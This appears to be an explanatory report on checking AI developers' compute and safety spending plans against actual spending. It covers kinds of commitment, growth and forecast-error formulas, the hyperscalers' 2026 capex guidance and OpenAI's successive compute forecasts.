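# Checking AI developers' compute and safety spending plans against what they have spent

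## What a spending commitment is and how it can be checked

Companies that develop advanced AI systems announce, sometimes years ahead, how much they will spend on compute, the computing power they use to train, study and run their models. Some also promise money, staff or compute for safety research, which aims to keep these systems from doing serious harm. Suppliers, investors and governments plan around these announcements, but years can pass before anyone sees whether the companies spent the money. In the meantime, an outsider can compare a plan with past spending by the same company or similar ones to see how big a change it would require.

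Checking a spending commitment takes simple arithmetic, but getting the right inputs is hard. Newspapers use "commitment" both for contracts that a court would enforce and for remarks that the speaker could take back the next day. Plans also often count dollars differently than records of past spending do.

### Six kinds of statement

The loosest kind of spending commitment is an aspiration, a statement of what a company would like to do. Most letters of intent are aspirations, even when they name large sums. In September 2025 the chip designer NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under which it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as new data centres came into use. Ten weeks later NVIDIA's finance chief told investors that the two companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025), and by February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen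 Huang, was telling journalists that the investment "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Huang had a point, since the original press release used both "intends" and "up to", and neither side could expect a court to make the other pay on wording like that.

A forecast gives the amount a company expects to spend, and nobody can force the company to meet it. Investors who lost money can sue if the forecast misled them, but such a suit punishes dishonesty and doesn't make the company spend the amount it forecast. Under a defence that American courts call "bespeaks caution", investors have no claim if the forecast carried adequate warnings and the company made it without intent to deceive. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that private companies can use this defence as well as public ones, though the exact standard varies between federal circuits.

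Guidance is a listed company's published forecast of its own spending, usually for the current year. Section 78u-5 of title 15 of the U.S. Code protects "forward-looking statements", including projections of capital expenditure, from some private lawsuits. The plaintiff loses if the company labelled the projection as forward-looking and named the important factors that could make it wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the executive behind the projection knew it was false. The section does not require companies to update guidance that has gone out of date. It covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case. It also excludes statements that a company makes in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A developer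 preparing for an IPO therefore has less protection for its projections than Amazon or Microsoft has.

A pledge is a promise to set aside a sum of money, a number of staff or a share of compute for a purpose. OpenAI has pledged compute and money for safety. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes. The people who would benefit from a pledge have usually paid nothing for it and signed nothing, so in most cases no one has a contract to sue on. Pressure to keep the pledge comes instead from employees, journalists and customers. If a company writes a pledge into an agreement, such as a grant agreement or a deal with a utility, the other party can then enforce it.

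A contract with an upper limit on spending is legally binding but may oblige the buyer to spend very little. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), describes deals worth "up to $120.5 billion" for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that Anthropic could largely cancel a smaller, earlier version on 90 days' notice. Under a term like that, the seller can sue for fees already due and for the notice period, so the buyer is committed to roughly three months of fees at any time, whatever the upper limit.

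The strictest kind is the non-cancellable purchase obligation, a contract that the buyer cannot cancel freely. The SEC used to define a purchase obligation in its disclosure rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management’s discussion and analysis of financial condition and results of operations* (2020) preserves the wording. The buyer must have a binding, enforceable agreement that specifies all the significant terms, including a fixed or minimum quantity, some provision for the price, and the approximate timing. The definition does not mention cancellation, so a contract could meet it and still contain an exit clause. The narrower, non-cancellable kind is the useful one for judging plans.

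Many such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. An accounting guide from O'Reilly places them among the "unconditional purchase obligations" of the US accounting standard on commitments. Anthropic's contract with Amazon works this way. It sets a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, and if Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, an arrangement Mint's *Explained* calls a true-up. The seller can enforce this in court, but it can collect only from a buyer that has money, and the two parties can always renegotiate. A seller that owns part of the buyer, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, may well prefer renegotiation to a lawsuit.

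Outsiders learn about obligations of this kind mainly from company filings. Listed companies once had to include a table of their contractual obligations, by type and by when payment was due, but the SEC (2021) abolished that requirement. Under the current rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300*, they must instead discuss their material cash requirements, including the type of obligation and the period, with the next 12 months covered separately from later periods. Some companies still include a table. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), Anthropic left its table blank in several drafts before filling it in with an amendment of 2 November 2026, and the completed table left out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts.

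The balance sheet is a poor guide to a company's spending commitments because a contract for services that the seller has yet to deliver normally creates no recorded liability. For this reason, Deloitte's accounting guidance advises companies to consider disclosing firm contracts whether or not they have recorded a liability.

### What can be counted

Suppose a developer buys chips for $5 billion and expects them to last five years. Its capital expenditure, the money it spends on lasting assets, is $5 billion in the year of purchase. Its accounting expense is $1 billion a year for five years, as the chips lose value in its accounts. The cash leaves when it pays the supplier, either at once or over several years if the supplier lends it the money. If the developer instead rents the same chips from a cloud company for $1.4 billion a year, it has no capital expenditure. The $5 billion appears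 in the cloud company's accounts instead, so adding the two companies' spending together counts the chips twice.

Leases have features of both buying and renting. When a long lease starts, the company generally records an asset and a liability for the promised payments, although it will pay the cash over years. Anthropic's filing therefore lists operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments separately. Their total measures promised payments, not planned capital expenditure.

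Cash burn is the cash a developer spends minus the cash it takes in, so a developer with a $10 billion compute bill can burn nothing if its customers pay enough. For the first half of 2026, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had almost $9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of which was an accounting adjustment tied to its financing agreements. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. Of these four figures, only the compute and infrastructure expense measures compute. Someone who used the net loss as the baseline for a compute plan would overstate compute spending by a factor of about nine.

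Anthropic spreads compute expense in its accounts across the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the baseline for any plan that concerns research compute, the part that goes into developing models.

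Developers also announce plans in physical units, such as numbers of chips or gigawatts of power. A chip count means little without the model, since each generation does more work than the last. A plan in gigawatts gives the electrical power a set of data centres could draw. Outsiders can check it against building permits, grid connections and satellite pictures, which they can't do for most dollar figures. Power capacity doesn't show how heavily the chips are used, however. For a rough conversion, The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* puts one planned 10-gigawatt campus at more than $500 billion, or over $50 billion per gigawatt. That price includes the chips, but many quoted data centre prices don't, so any conversion depends on whether the price includes them.

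Some developers state their commitments as a percentage of compute. Readers can't work out the amount unless they know the total and its date, because a fifth of the chips a company owns today could be a tiny part of what it will own in three years.

Comparing a company's total commitments with last year's spending is close to meaningless without the dates when payments fall due. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with payments stretching as far as 2045. Of that total, $70.7 billion, or under 8%, falls due in the first year, which ends in September 2027.

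### How good the evidence on past spending is

Audited accounts are the most reliable source because an outside accountant has tested the figures, the categories follow published rules, and the company faces legal liability for false figures. Quarterly and half-yearly figures deserve slightly less trust, even in an official filing, because auditors usually review them less thoroughly or not at all.

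Company statements outside the accounts rank next. The company knows the actual figures, but it also chooses how to define what it reports. For example, according to National Law Review, Anthropic calculates "run-rate revenue" by multiplying its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adding its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Anthropic discloses this method, but the result is still a projection from one month rather than a record of a year. Claims about annualised compute spending should be read the same way.

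Outside estimates come third. A good one states its method and gives a range, and its value depends on which kinds of spending the estimator combined. In October 2026 MarketWatch put Anthropic's infrastructure deals at up to $807 billion by adding fixed commitments to potential spending on different terms. IBTimes UK rightly warns against treating that total as fixed liabilities.

Unnamed sources are sometimes the only evidence available, but they rank last because a reader can't inspect the document or assess the motive of the person who described it.

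This order does not always hold in practice, because the quality of a number depends on both who prepared it and how it reached the public. Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential prospectus a month before the company filed publicly. Its report was better evidence than an anonymous remark but worse than a filing, because readers could not look up the footnotes. Leaked audited accounts have the same defect. One way around this is to read the other party's filings. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that the companies that supply Anthropic's capital report what they put in. Amazon's quarterly report, for example, records $8.0 billion invested in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) from 2023 to 2025.

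### The checks as formulas

Call last year's spending the baseline, B. Call the planned total T and the number of years it covers n. The crudest check is planned total over baseline:

T / B

Dividing by the number of years as well gives the average planned year as a multiple of the baseline, T / (n × B). Spending plans normally climb from year to year, and neither figure allows for that. The implied growth rate does. It is the constant yearly growth that would carry spending from the baseline to the planned total, and it comes from solving this equation for g:

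B(g + g² + … + gⁿ) = T

Here g is a growth factor, so 1 means spending stays flat, 1.5 means it grows 50% a year and 2 means it doubles every year. For long plans there is no simple formula for g, but a spreadsheet can find it quickly by trial and error.

A hypothetical developer spent $10 billion last year and plans to spend $620 billion over the next five years. The planned total is 62 times last year's spending, and the yearly average is 12.4 times. If spending grows by the same factor g each year, g is 2, because 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62.

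| Year | Spending if it doubles yearly | Multiple of last year | Share of the $620bn spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | 2 | 3% |
| 2 | $40bn | 4 | 10% |
| 3 | $80bn | 8 | 23% |
| 4 | $160bn | 16 | 48% |
| 5 | $320bn | 32 | 100% |

If a developer plans to double its spending every year for five years, it plans to spend 62 times what it spent last year. A critic can cite that figure, but it compares five years of spending with one. The planned yearly average, 12.4 times last year's spending, is a fairer comparison. A defender can reply that spending only has to double each year and that, if it also doubled last year, the plan continues the same growth rate. This is true, but it makes the plan sound easier than it is, because five doublings in a row are much harder than one, and the fifth year alone would cost more than the first four together.

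The last column matters for early checks because a developer exactly on schedule will have spent only about a tenth of the money after two years. The unspent 90 per cent would not be evidence of failure at that point. The better early test is whether the developer spent close to $20 billion in year one.

Constant growth is an assumption. The same $620 billion could also be spent evenly, at $124 billion a year, which would require an immediate twelvefold increase in annual spending. Where a developer publishes yearly figures, those should replace g.

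When a company is growing fast, the choice of baseline can change the implied growth rate considerably. Suppose the invented developer's spending rose during last year and reached an annual rate of $15 billion in the final quarter. With that rate as the baseline, the plan is 41 times B, and the implied growth falls from 100% to about 81% a year. Both baselines are defensible, and anyone who quotes one should say which it is. The baseline must also cover the same spending as the plan, whether that is all compute or only research compute, and rented capacity must be included in both or in neither.

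Once a year is over, forecast error measures how far the forecast missed:

(actual − forecast) / forecast

If a company forecasts $20 billion in spending, the forecast error is +25% if it spends $25 billion and −25% if it spends $15 billion. A positive error means only that the company spent more than it expected. The cause could be strong demand or higher chip prices, and neither amounts to keeping a promise. The error also depends on the forecast's date. A company that revises its forecast every quarter will look very accurate if the checker uses its November forecast for a year that ends in December.

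The revision between two dated editions of a forecast is (new − old) / old, and both editions must cover the same years and the same kinds of spending. Companies often move the end date when they change the total. If the invented developer replaces its plan with one for $700 billion over six years, it can truthfully announce a total 13% higher. But from the same $10 billion baseline, the new plan implies growth of only about 78% a year, which puts about $384 billion in the first five years, 38% less than before.

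Safety share is safety spending (or safety compute) divided by a stated total for the same period. It matters whether a safety pledge fixes the sum or the share. If the invented developer spent $1 billion on safety last year, its share was 10%. Continuing to spend $1 billion a year would reduce the share to 0.3% by the fifth year as its total spending grows, while keeping the share at 10% would require $32 billion in that year. A share of research compute also sounds larger than it is. If research takes half of all compute, 10% of research compute is 5% of the total.

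### Judging a plan by how similar plans turned out

The formulas measure how demanding a plan is, but not how likely the developer is to carry it out. For that, the record of past plans is better evidence than the record of past spending. A reference class is a group of earlier plans similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to be informative. The checker chooses the group before looking at the outcomes, includes every plan that belongs in it, even those that companies quietly dropped, and calculates the forecast error of each. The median error gives a correction for the new plan, and the spread of the errors gives a margin of uncertainty.

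If ten comparable five-year plans had a median error of −30%, the best guess for the invented developer would be $434 billion instead of $620 billion. Reaching $434 billion would still take growth of about 83% a year. A fairly mild change in the growth rate is enough to produce a shortfall that looks like collapse or an equally dramatic overshoot.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about which reference class to use, and the choice often decides the answer. The yearly guidance of the big cloud companies is a large, well-documented class, but it covers only about a year and comes from companies with plenty of cash. A developer's own earlier forecasts are a closer match, but there are few of them and each overlaps with the one before. Letters of intent and unsigned promises need a separate class. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that besides the $100 billion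 investment, Nvidia offered to back a 10-gigawatt project for OpenAI and then proposed to cover only half of it at first. Because Nvidia made both retreats with the same partner, they are hardly independent cases and should not be used to compute a failure rate.

If the past is a poor guide to a company's growth, the range of plausible spending widens on both sides of the planned figure, which gives no extra reason to believe the figure itself. A defender of a very large plan may argue that no reference class fits because no company has grown like this before, but that argument would excuse any plan. It does have some merit, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and a forecaster who relied on ordinary software companies would have badly underestimated it.

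### Why "safety" has no accounting definition

Accounting rules classify spending by what a company receives and when it pays, with little regard for purpose. The SEC currently asks companies for the "general purpose" of their material cash requirements, but a company can answer "compute and infrastructure" without giving more detail. No standard requires a developer to report safety spending separately, so the developer decides what to count as safety spending when calculating the safety share.

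Even an honest developer would find it hard to separate safety spending from other spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public and also makes the model easier to sell to businesses. Tests for dangerous abilities also give product teams information they want about what the model can do. Software that screens customers' requests may run on the same chips as the model, which hides its cost within the cost of serving customers. Protecting the model from thieves protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. Compute is harder to classify than money because it has fewer labels showing what it was used for. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

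The developer in the earlier example, which spent $10 billion last year, might have spent $200 million on research whose only purpose was to understand and control its models, $500 million on pre-release testing and security, and $800 million on safety training and screening requests. Its safety share would be 2%, 7% or 15%, depending on how many of those items count. An auditor could confirm every sum but would have no standard for choosing among the three percentages. The most outsiders can reasonably ask is that the developer list what it includes and keep that list the same from year to year, so that the trend is meaningful even if the percentage itself isn't. Without such a list, a developer under pressure to show a higher share can relabel work it was already doing.

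## Cloud companies' capital spending guidance and what they spent

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook) report their capital expenditure every quarter and give investors guidance for the year. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing capacity to AI developers, while Meta builds mainly for its own products. All four are listed in the United States, so anyone can check in their public filings whether they spent the money.

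The table compares forecasts with actual spending for Meta in 2023 and for Microsoft in three recent quarters. Because 2026 is unfinished, the rows for that year show how far each of the four companies has revised its forecast. Percentages for ranges use the midpoint. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, but its forecast in the last row is for the calendar year.

| Company and period | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Spent | Error or revision |
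|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | $34–37bn | $30–33bn (early 2023) | $28.1bn | Error: −21% on the earlier range, −11% on the later |
| Microsoft, July–September 2025 | $30bn (July 2025) | – | about $34.8bn | Error: +16% |
| Microsoft, April–June 2026 | over $40bn (April) | – | $41bn | Error: about +2% |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | $50bn (July) | – | $45.2bn | Error: −10% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $200bn (February) | $220bn (July) | unfinished | Revision: +10% |
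| Alphabet, 2026 | about $190bn (before July) | $195–205bn (July) | unfinished | Revision: +5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $130–145bn (July) | $135–145bn (October) | unfinished | Revision: +2% |
| Microsoft, calendar 2026 | $190bn (April) | $175bn (July), $170bn (October) | $118.1bn by September | Revision: −11% |

### Misses in both directions

Meta's spending in 2023 is the clearest counter-example to the pattern seen at Amazon and Alphabet in 2026, when spending ran above forecast. According to Converge Digest's *Meta trims 2023 data center construction plans*, Meta cut its forecast by about $4 billion early in 2023 because it was switching to a cheaper data centre design that could handle both AI and other work. It then spent $28.1 billion, below even the reduced range. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect a lower price for the same capacity rather than less interest in building.

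Microsoft spent more than it forecast in one quarter and less than it forecast in the same quarter a year later. In July 2025 it projected $30 billion in capital spending for July–September, according to the investing blog The Fifth Person. It spent about $34.8 billion, 16% more than projected. That figure is calculated from the following year's results. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that spending in July–September 2026 rose 30% from a year earlier to $45.2 billion. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion for that quarter, so it spent about 10% less than forecast.

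Companies also revised their 2026 forecasts in both directions. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Alphabet raised its forecast in July and left it unchanged in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Meta (2026) raised only the bottom of its range in October. Microsoft cut its forecast twice, the first time mostly because of an accounting change explained below.

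Amazon's $220 billion forecast for 2026 looks low. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus net purchases of property and equipment. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, so its net purchases were $210.7 billion. To end the calendar year at $220 billion, it can spend only $9.3 billion more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than it did in the fourth quarter of 2025. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter. Spending that much again would fit the forecast only if more than half of Amazon's 2025 spending came in that year's final quarter, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's payments will fall sharply in the fourth quarter or it will exceed a forecast that it repeated with two months of the year left.

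Microsoft would have to spend about $51.9 billion in the final quarter to reach its latest guidance, 15% more than it spent in the third. Alphabet and Meta look closer to their guidance ranges. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Four quarters at that rate would total about $205 billion, and four at Meta's third-quarter rate of $34.9 billion would total $140 billion. These totals are a rough check because spending usually varies from quarter to quarter.

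### Why one year should be easier to forecast than five

A company forecasting the current year has already ordered most of the chips and started most of the buildings, and there is less time for demand, prices or its own strategy to change than in a longer forecast. Amazon's February forecast implied spending growth of 56% over 2025, and its July forecast implied 72%. For one year, that is a difference of $20 billion, or 10%. If each growth rate continued for five years, total spending would be 45% higher at the faster rate. The five-year case is an illustration, not a prediction for Amazon, but the same compounding applies to any long plan built on an assumed growth rate.

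However, an existing order doesn't determine when the spending will happen. Microsoft's October cut of $5 billion was due to outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026), and the finance chief, Amy Hood, expected spending to pick up once the capacity arrived. A delay from December to January counts as a miss in a one-year forecast but barely changes a five-year total. So some of the errors in the table would matter less in a long plan, while errors about growth would matter much more.

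The companies can also change some of their plans. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in July–September 2026 went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from half in the same quarter of 2025, according to 财联社. Hood told analysts that the company could slow its server purchases if demand changed and delay parts of its building programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). That flexibility matters much more over five years than over the few months left in a financial year.

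Securities law gives companies only a limited incentive to make their guidance accurate, because they can be punished for dishonest guidance but generally not for honest mistakes that came with proper warnings. Microsoft (2026) opened its July call with such a warning. The accuracy of guidance comes mostly from its short horizon and from what the company already knows about its orders.

### What the dollars pay for

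Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of AI compute. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. Microsoft's short-lived assets include ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and Meta's redesigned data centres were meant for both AI and other work. None of the forecasts in the table separates AI from the rest, so an error in the total could come from spending that has little to do with AI.

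Higher prices can also raise spending without adding capacity. When Microsoft forecast $190 billion for 2026, it said that about $25 billion of this came from higher component prices, so the same plan would have cost roughly $165 billion at the old prices. Amazon's $20 billion increase in July may be similar, since Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) attributes it to constraints in the supply of memory chips. If higher memory prices took up the whole increase, Amazon would end the year with no more computing power than it planned in February.

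Leases cause the most confusing differences. American accounting rules generally class a long lease as a finance lease, and treat it much like a purchase, if it covers most of the asset's useful life. Otherwise it usually counts as an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so a 15-year lease that would have covered a data centre's whole assumed life would now cover only 60% of it. In a passage that techstock01 quotes in *Microsoft*, the company explained that more of its future leases would therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure.

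That change alone lowered the forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion. Microsoft said its spending plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026). If Microsoft carries out those plans exactly, the year's result will still be at least $15 billion below the April forecast. The fair comparison is with the $175 billion figure, which Microsoft has so far reduced by only 3%.

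The four companies don't count the same things either. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta counts the principal as it pays it off. If both signed identical ten-year finance leases worth $10 billion, Microsoft's capital expenditure would rise by $10 billion at once, and Meta's by about $1 billion a year. Amazon counts cash purchases, minus sales proceeds and incentives. The four latest forecasts add up to about $730 billion, but this total mixes several definitions of spending.

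In January 2026 Meta listed payments to outside cloud companies among its expected expenses, separately from its capital spending. If Meta rented capacity it had planned to build, its capital spending could fall below its forecast even if it used just as much compute.

The yearly forecasts also leave out some of the largest commitments. CNA reports that Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. These sums give some indication of how much the companies have promised to pay in later years, but they can't be checked against a forecast for 2026.

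### How analysts did

Data firms average investment analysts' forecasts into a consensus. The consensus for Meta's 2026 capital spending was far too low a year ahead. In October 2025 Newsday, citing the data firm FactSet, reported that analysts expected $97 billion. The article uses the word "expenses", but the figure is almost certainly capital expenditure, because Meta's forecast for total expenses in 2026 was $162 billion to $169 billion. The middle of Meta's latest capital spending range is $140 billion, 44% above the consensus.

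On the day of that report, Meta (2025) said that its capital spending would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025 and that its compute needs had grown beyond what it expected a quarter earlier. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* took this to mean spending of more than $100 billion in 2026. That estimate was closer to the current forecast than the consensus was, but still well below it.

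Analysts' forecasts for a single quarter have been closer, and recently they have been too high for Microsoft. Microsoft spent $41 billion in April–June 2026, 3% below the $42.37 billion analysts expected, and $45.2 billion in July–September, 11% below the expected $50.67 billion. Amazon's third-quarter spending was well above analysts' forecasts, Asianet Newsable reports.

These short-range forecasts aren't independent of company guidance. Before Microsoft gave its $50 billion forecast for July–September 2026, analysts expected $56.02 billion, according to CNA. By the time the results came out, the consensus had dropped to within $1 billion of the company's figure. Some of that drop properly adjusted for the new lease accounting. Still, agreement between analysts and the company just before the results adds little confidence, because the analysts probably got most of their number from the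 company.

### Use as a reference class for private developers

There is a reasonable case for judging AI developers' plans by this record. Cloud companies buy from the same chip makers as developers, wait for the same power connections and build many of the data centres that developers rent. If Microsoft's suppliers are late, a developer that depends on Microsoft may get its compute late too. Cloud companies also publish results that outsiders can check, which private developers seldom do.

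These forecast errors are too few and too mixed for a median correction of the kind described earlier. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all faced the same surge in AI demand and the same component shortages in 2026, so their four forecasts are closer to one test than to four. Meta, by contrast, was cutting costs in 2023. A proper reference class would need every forecast the companies made over several years, including 2024 and 2025, with separate errors for forecasts made at the start of the year and in the autumn.

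The bigger objection is that these companies can afford to exceed their budgets. Amazon was spending more cash than it took in, but its operations still produced $168.3 billion in a year, so it could raise its budget when chips became more expensive. A developer that depends on new investment may have to buy fewer chips or persuade its suppliers to wait for payment. The upward revisions at Amazon and Alphabet are therefore poor evidence that a private developer will also spend more than it planned. Many developers also rent most of their compute, so their spending depends more on contract terms and usage than on construction schedules.

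Errors of 10% to 20% in either direction would be unsurprising in the first year of a developer's plan. Much richer cloud companies have missed their guidance by that much over a year or even a single quarter, and there is little reason to expect a private developer to do better. The cloud companies' guidance offers almost nothing to compare with a plan's later years. As late as October 2026, Alphabet and Amazon said only that their 2027 spending would rise significantly, without giving figures.

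## OpenAI's compute forecasts, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has told investors several times what it expects to spend through 2029 or 2030. Outsiders can therefore compare its successive long-range forecasts, which they can't do with the cloud companies' guidance. But OpenAI isn't publicly traded, and most of its figures reached the public through unnamed sources or leaked presentations. Journalists have also called cash burn "spending" and compared an eight-year total with a five-year one, which makes the forecasts look more erratic than they were.

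### The forecasts in order

At the start of 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $35 billion in cash through 2029. By September it expected to burn $115 billion. Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, calls this amount spending, but the yearly forecasts in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) are cash flows, net of revenue. For 2025, OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue and $9 billion of burn, so it planned to spend about $22 billion.

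Both articles relay a report by The Information, a technology news site, but they give different accounts of another of its figures, a cost of more than $150 billion by 2030. Wong applies it to all computing from 2025 through 2030, while The Decoder applies it only to inference, the running of finished models for users. The Decoder's version is more plausible because OpenAI's revenue and cash forecasts at the time implied total payments of about $626 billion over those six years, and compute is very unlikely to have been less than a quarter of that.

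Later in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the plans gave Bloomberg the same figure. In May OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

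Two larger totals date from July. Hess (2026) reported a rise from $600 billion to $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times later saw a July presentation that put spending on computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion by the end of 2030. The same presentation forecast cash burn of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

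OpenAI's newest forecast, from 1 December 2026, is that it will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with the company's finances.

| Date of forecast | Amount | Period | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about $35bn | 2025–2029 | cash burn | The Information, via The Decoder |
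| September 2025 | $115bn | 2025–2029 | cash burn | The Information, via Wong |
| September 2025 | over $150bn | to 2030 | inference, or all compute | The Information, via The Decoder and Wong |
| Late 2025 | $1.4tn | about eight years | infrastructure for 30 GW | Altman, via The Manila Times |
| February 2026 | about $600bn | through 2030 | compute | unnamed sources, via The Manila Times and Ghaffary |
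| May 2026 | $50bn | 2026 | compute | Brockman's testimony, via Bloomberg Law |
| May 2026 | about $305bn | 2026–2030 | cash burn | Stan |
| July 2026 | $750bn | by 2030 | compute | Hess |
| July 2026 | $856bn | to end of 2030 | compute and infrastructure | leaked presentation, via CNA |
| July 2026 | $278bn | 2026–2030 | cash burn | leaked presentation, via CNA |
| December 2026 | $45bn, then $40bn | 2026, then 2027 | cash burn | unnamed sources, via The Information |

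### Which forecasts are revisions of each other

The first two cash forecasts cover 2025–2029, but the third moved the period to 2026–2030. All of them can be restated for 2026–2030 using The Decoder's yearly figures. The total payments below are revenue plus cash burn.

| Forecast | Revenue, 2026–2030 | Cash flow, 2026–2030 | Implied total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | +$14bn | – |
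| September 2025 | $535bn | −$69bn | $604bn |
| May 2026 | – | −$305bn | – |
| July 2026 | $840bn | −$278bn | $1,118bn |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent over these five years. By May 2026, it expected to spend $305 billion more than it took in. This change is much larger than the well-known $80 billion revision. The later forecasts use free cash flow and the earlier ones may define cash flow a little differently, but no likely difference in definition would explain a gap this large.

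OpenAI raised its planned compute spending through 2030 from $600 billion in February to $750 billion in July, an increase of 25%. These two totals are the easiest to compare because both cover compute over the same period. A July presentation gave a figure of $856 billion. Stan calculates that this is 43% above the February target but warns that the categories may differ, since the presentation counted infrastructure as well as compute. The two July figures differ by $106 billion, and a further increase within the same month is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In September 2025 OpenAI was planning to put nearly $100 billion into its own data centres and chips by 2030, according to The Decoder. The similarity between the two amounts may be a coincidence, but if only the larger July figure includes those assets, OpenAI raised its planned compute spending by 25% rather than 43%.

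OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* (2026), and a company negotiating for capacity has some reason to show large plans.

Stan attributes the fall in burn from May to July, while compute plans were rising, to how much construction OpenAI's partners finance. Higher expected revenue could have had the same effect. In February, OpenAI forecast more than $280 billion of revenue for 2030, and in July it forecast $350 billion.

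### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

The February total stopped at 2030, while Altman's covered about eight years, so the two are not directly comparable. Many readers took the February figure for a drastic cut, a mistake that is easy to make from Ghaffary's article because it gives the two totals in consecutive sentences.

In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030 and its total compute commitments at $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). On their schedule, ending the forecast in 2030 instead of 2033 accounts for $608 billion of the $800 billion drop, or about three quarters. The remaining $192 billion would be a 24% cut from $792 billion.

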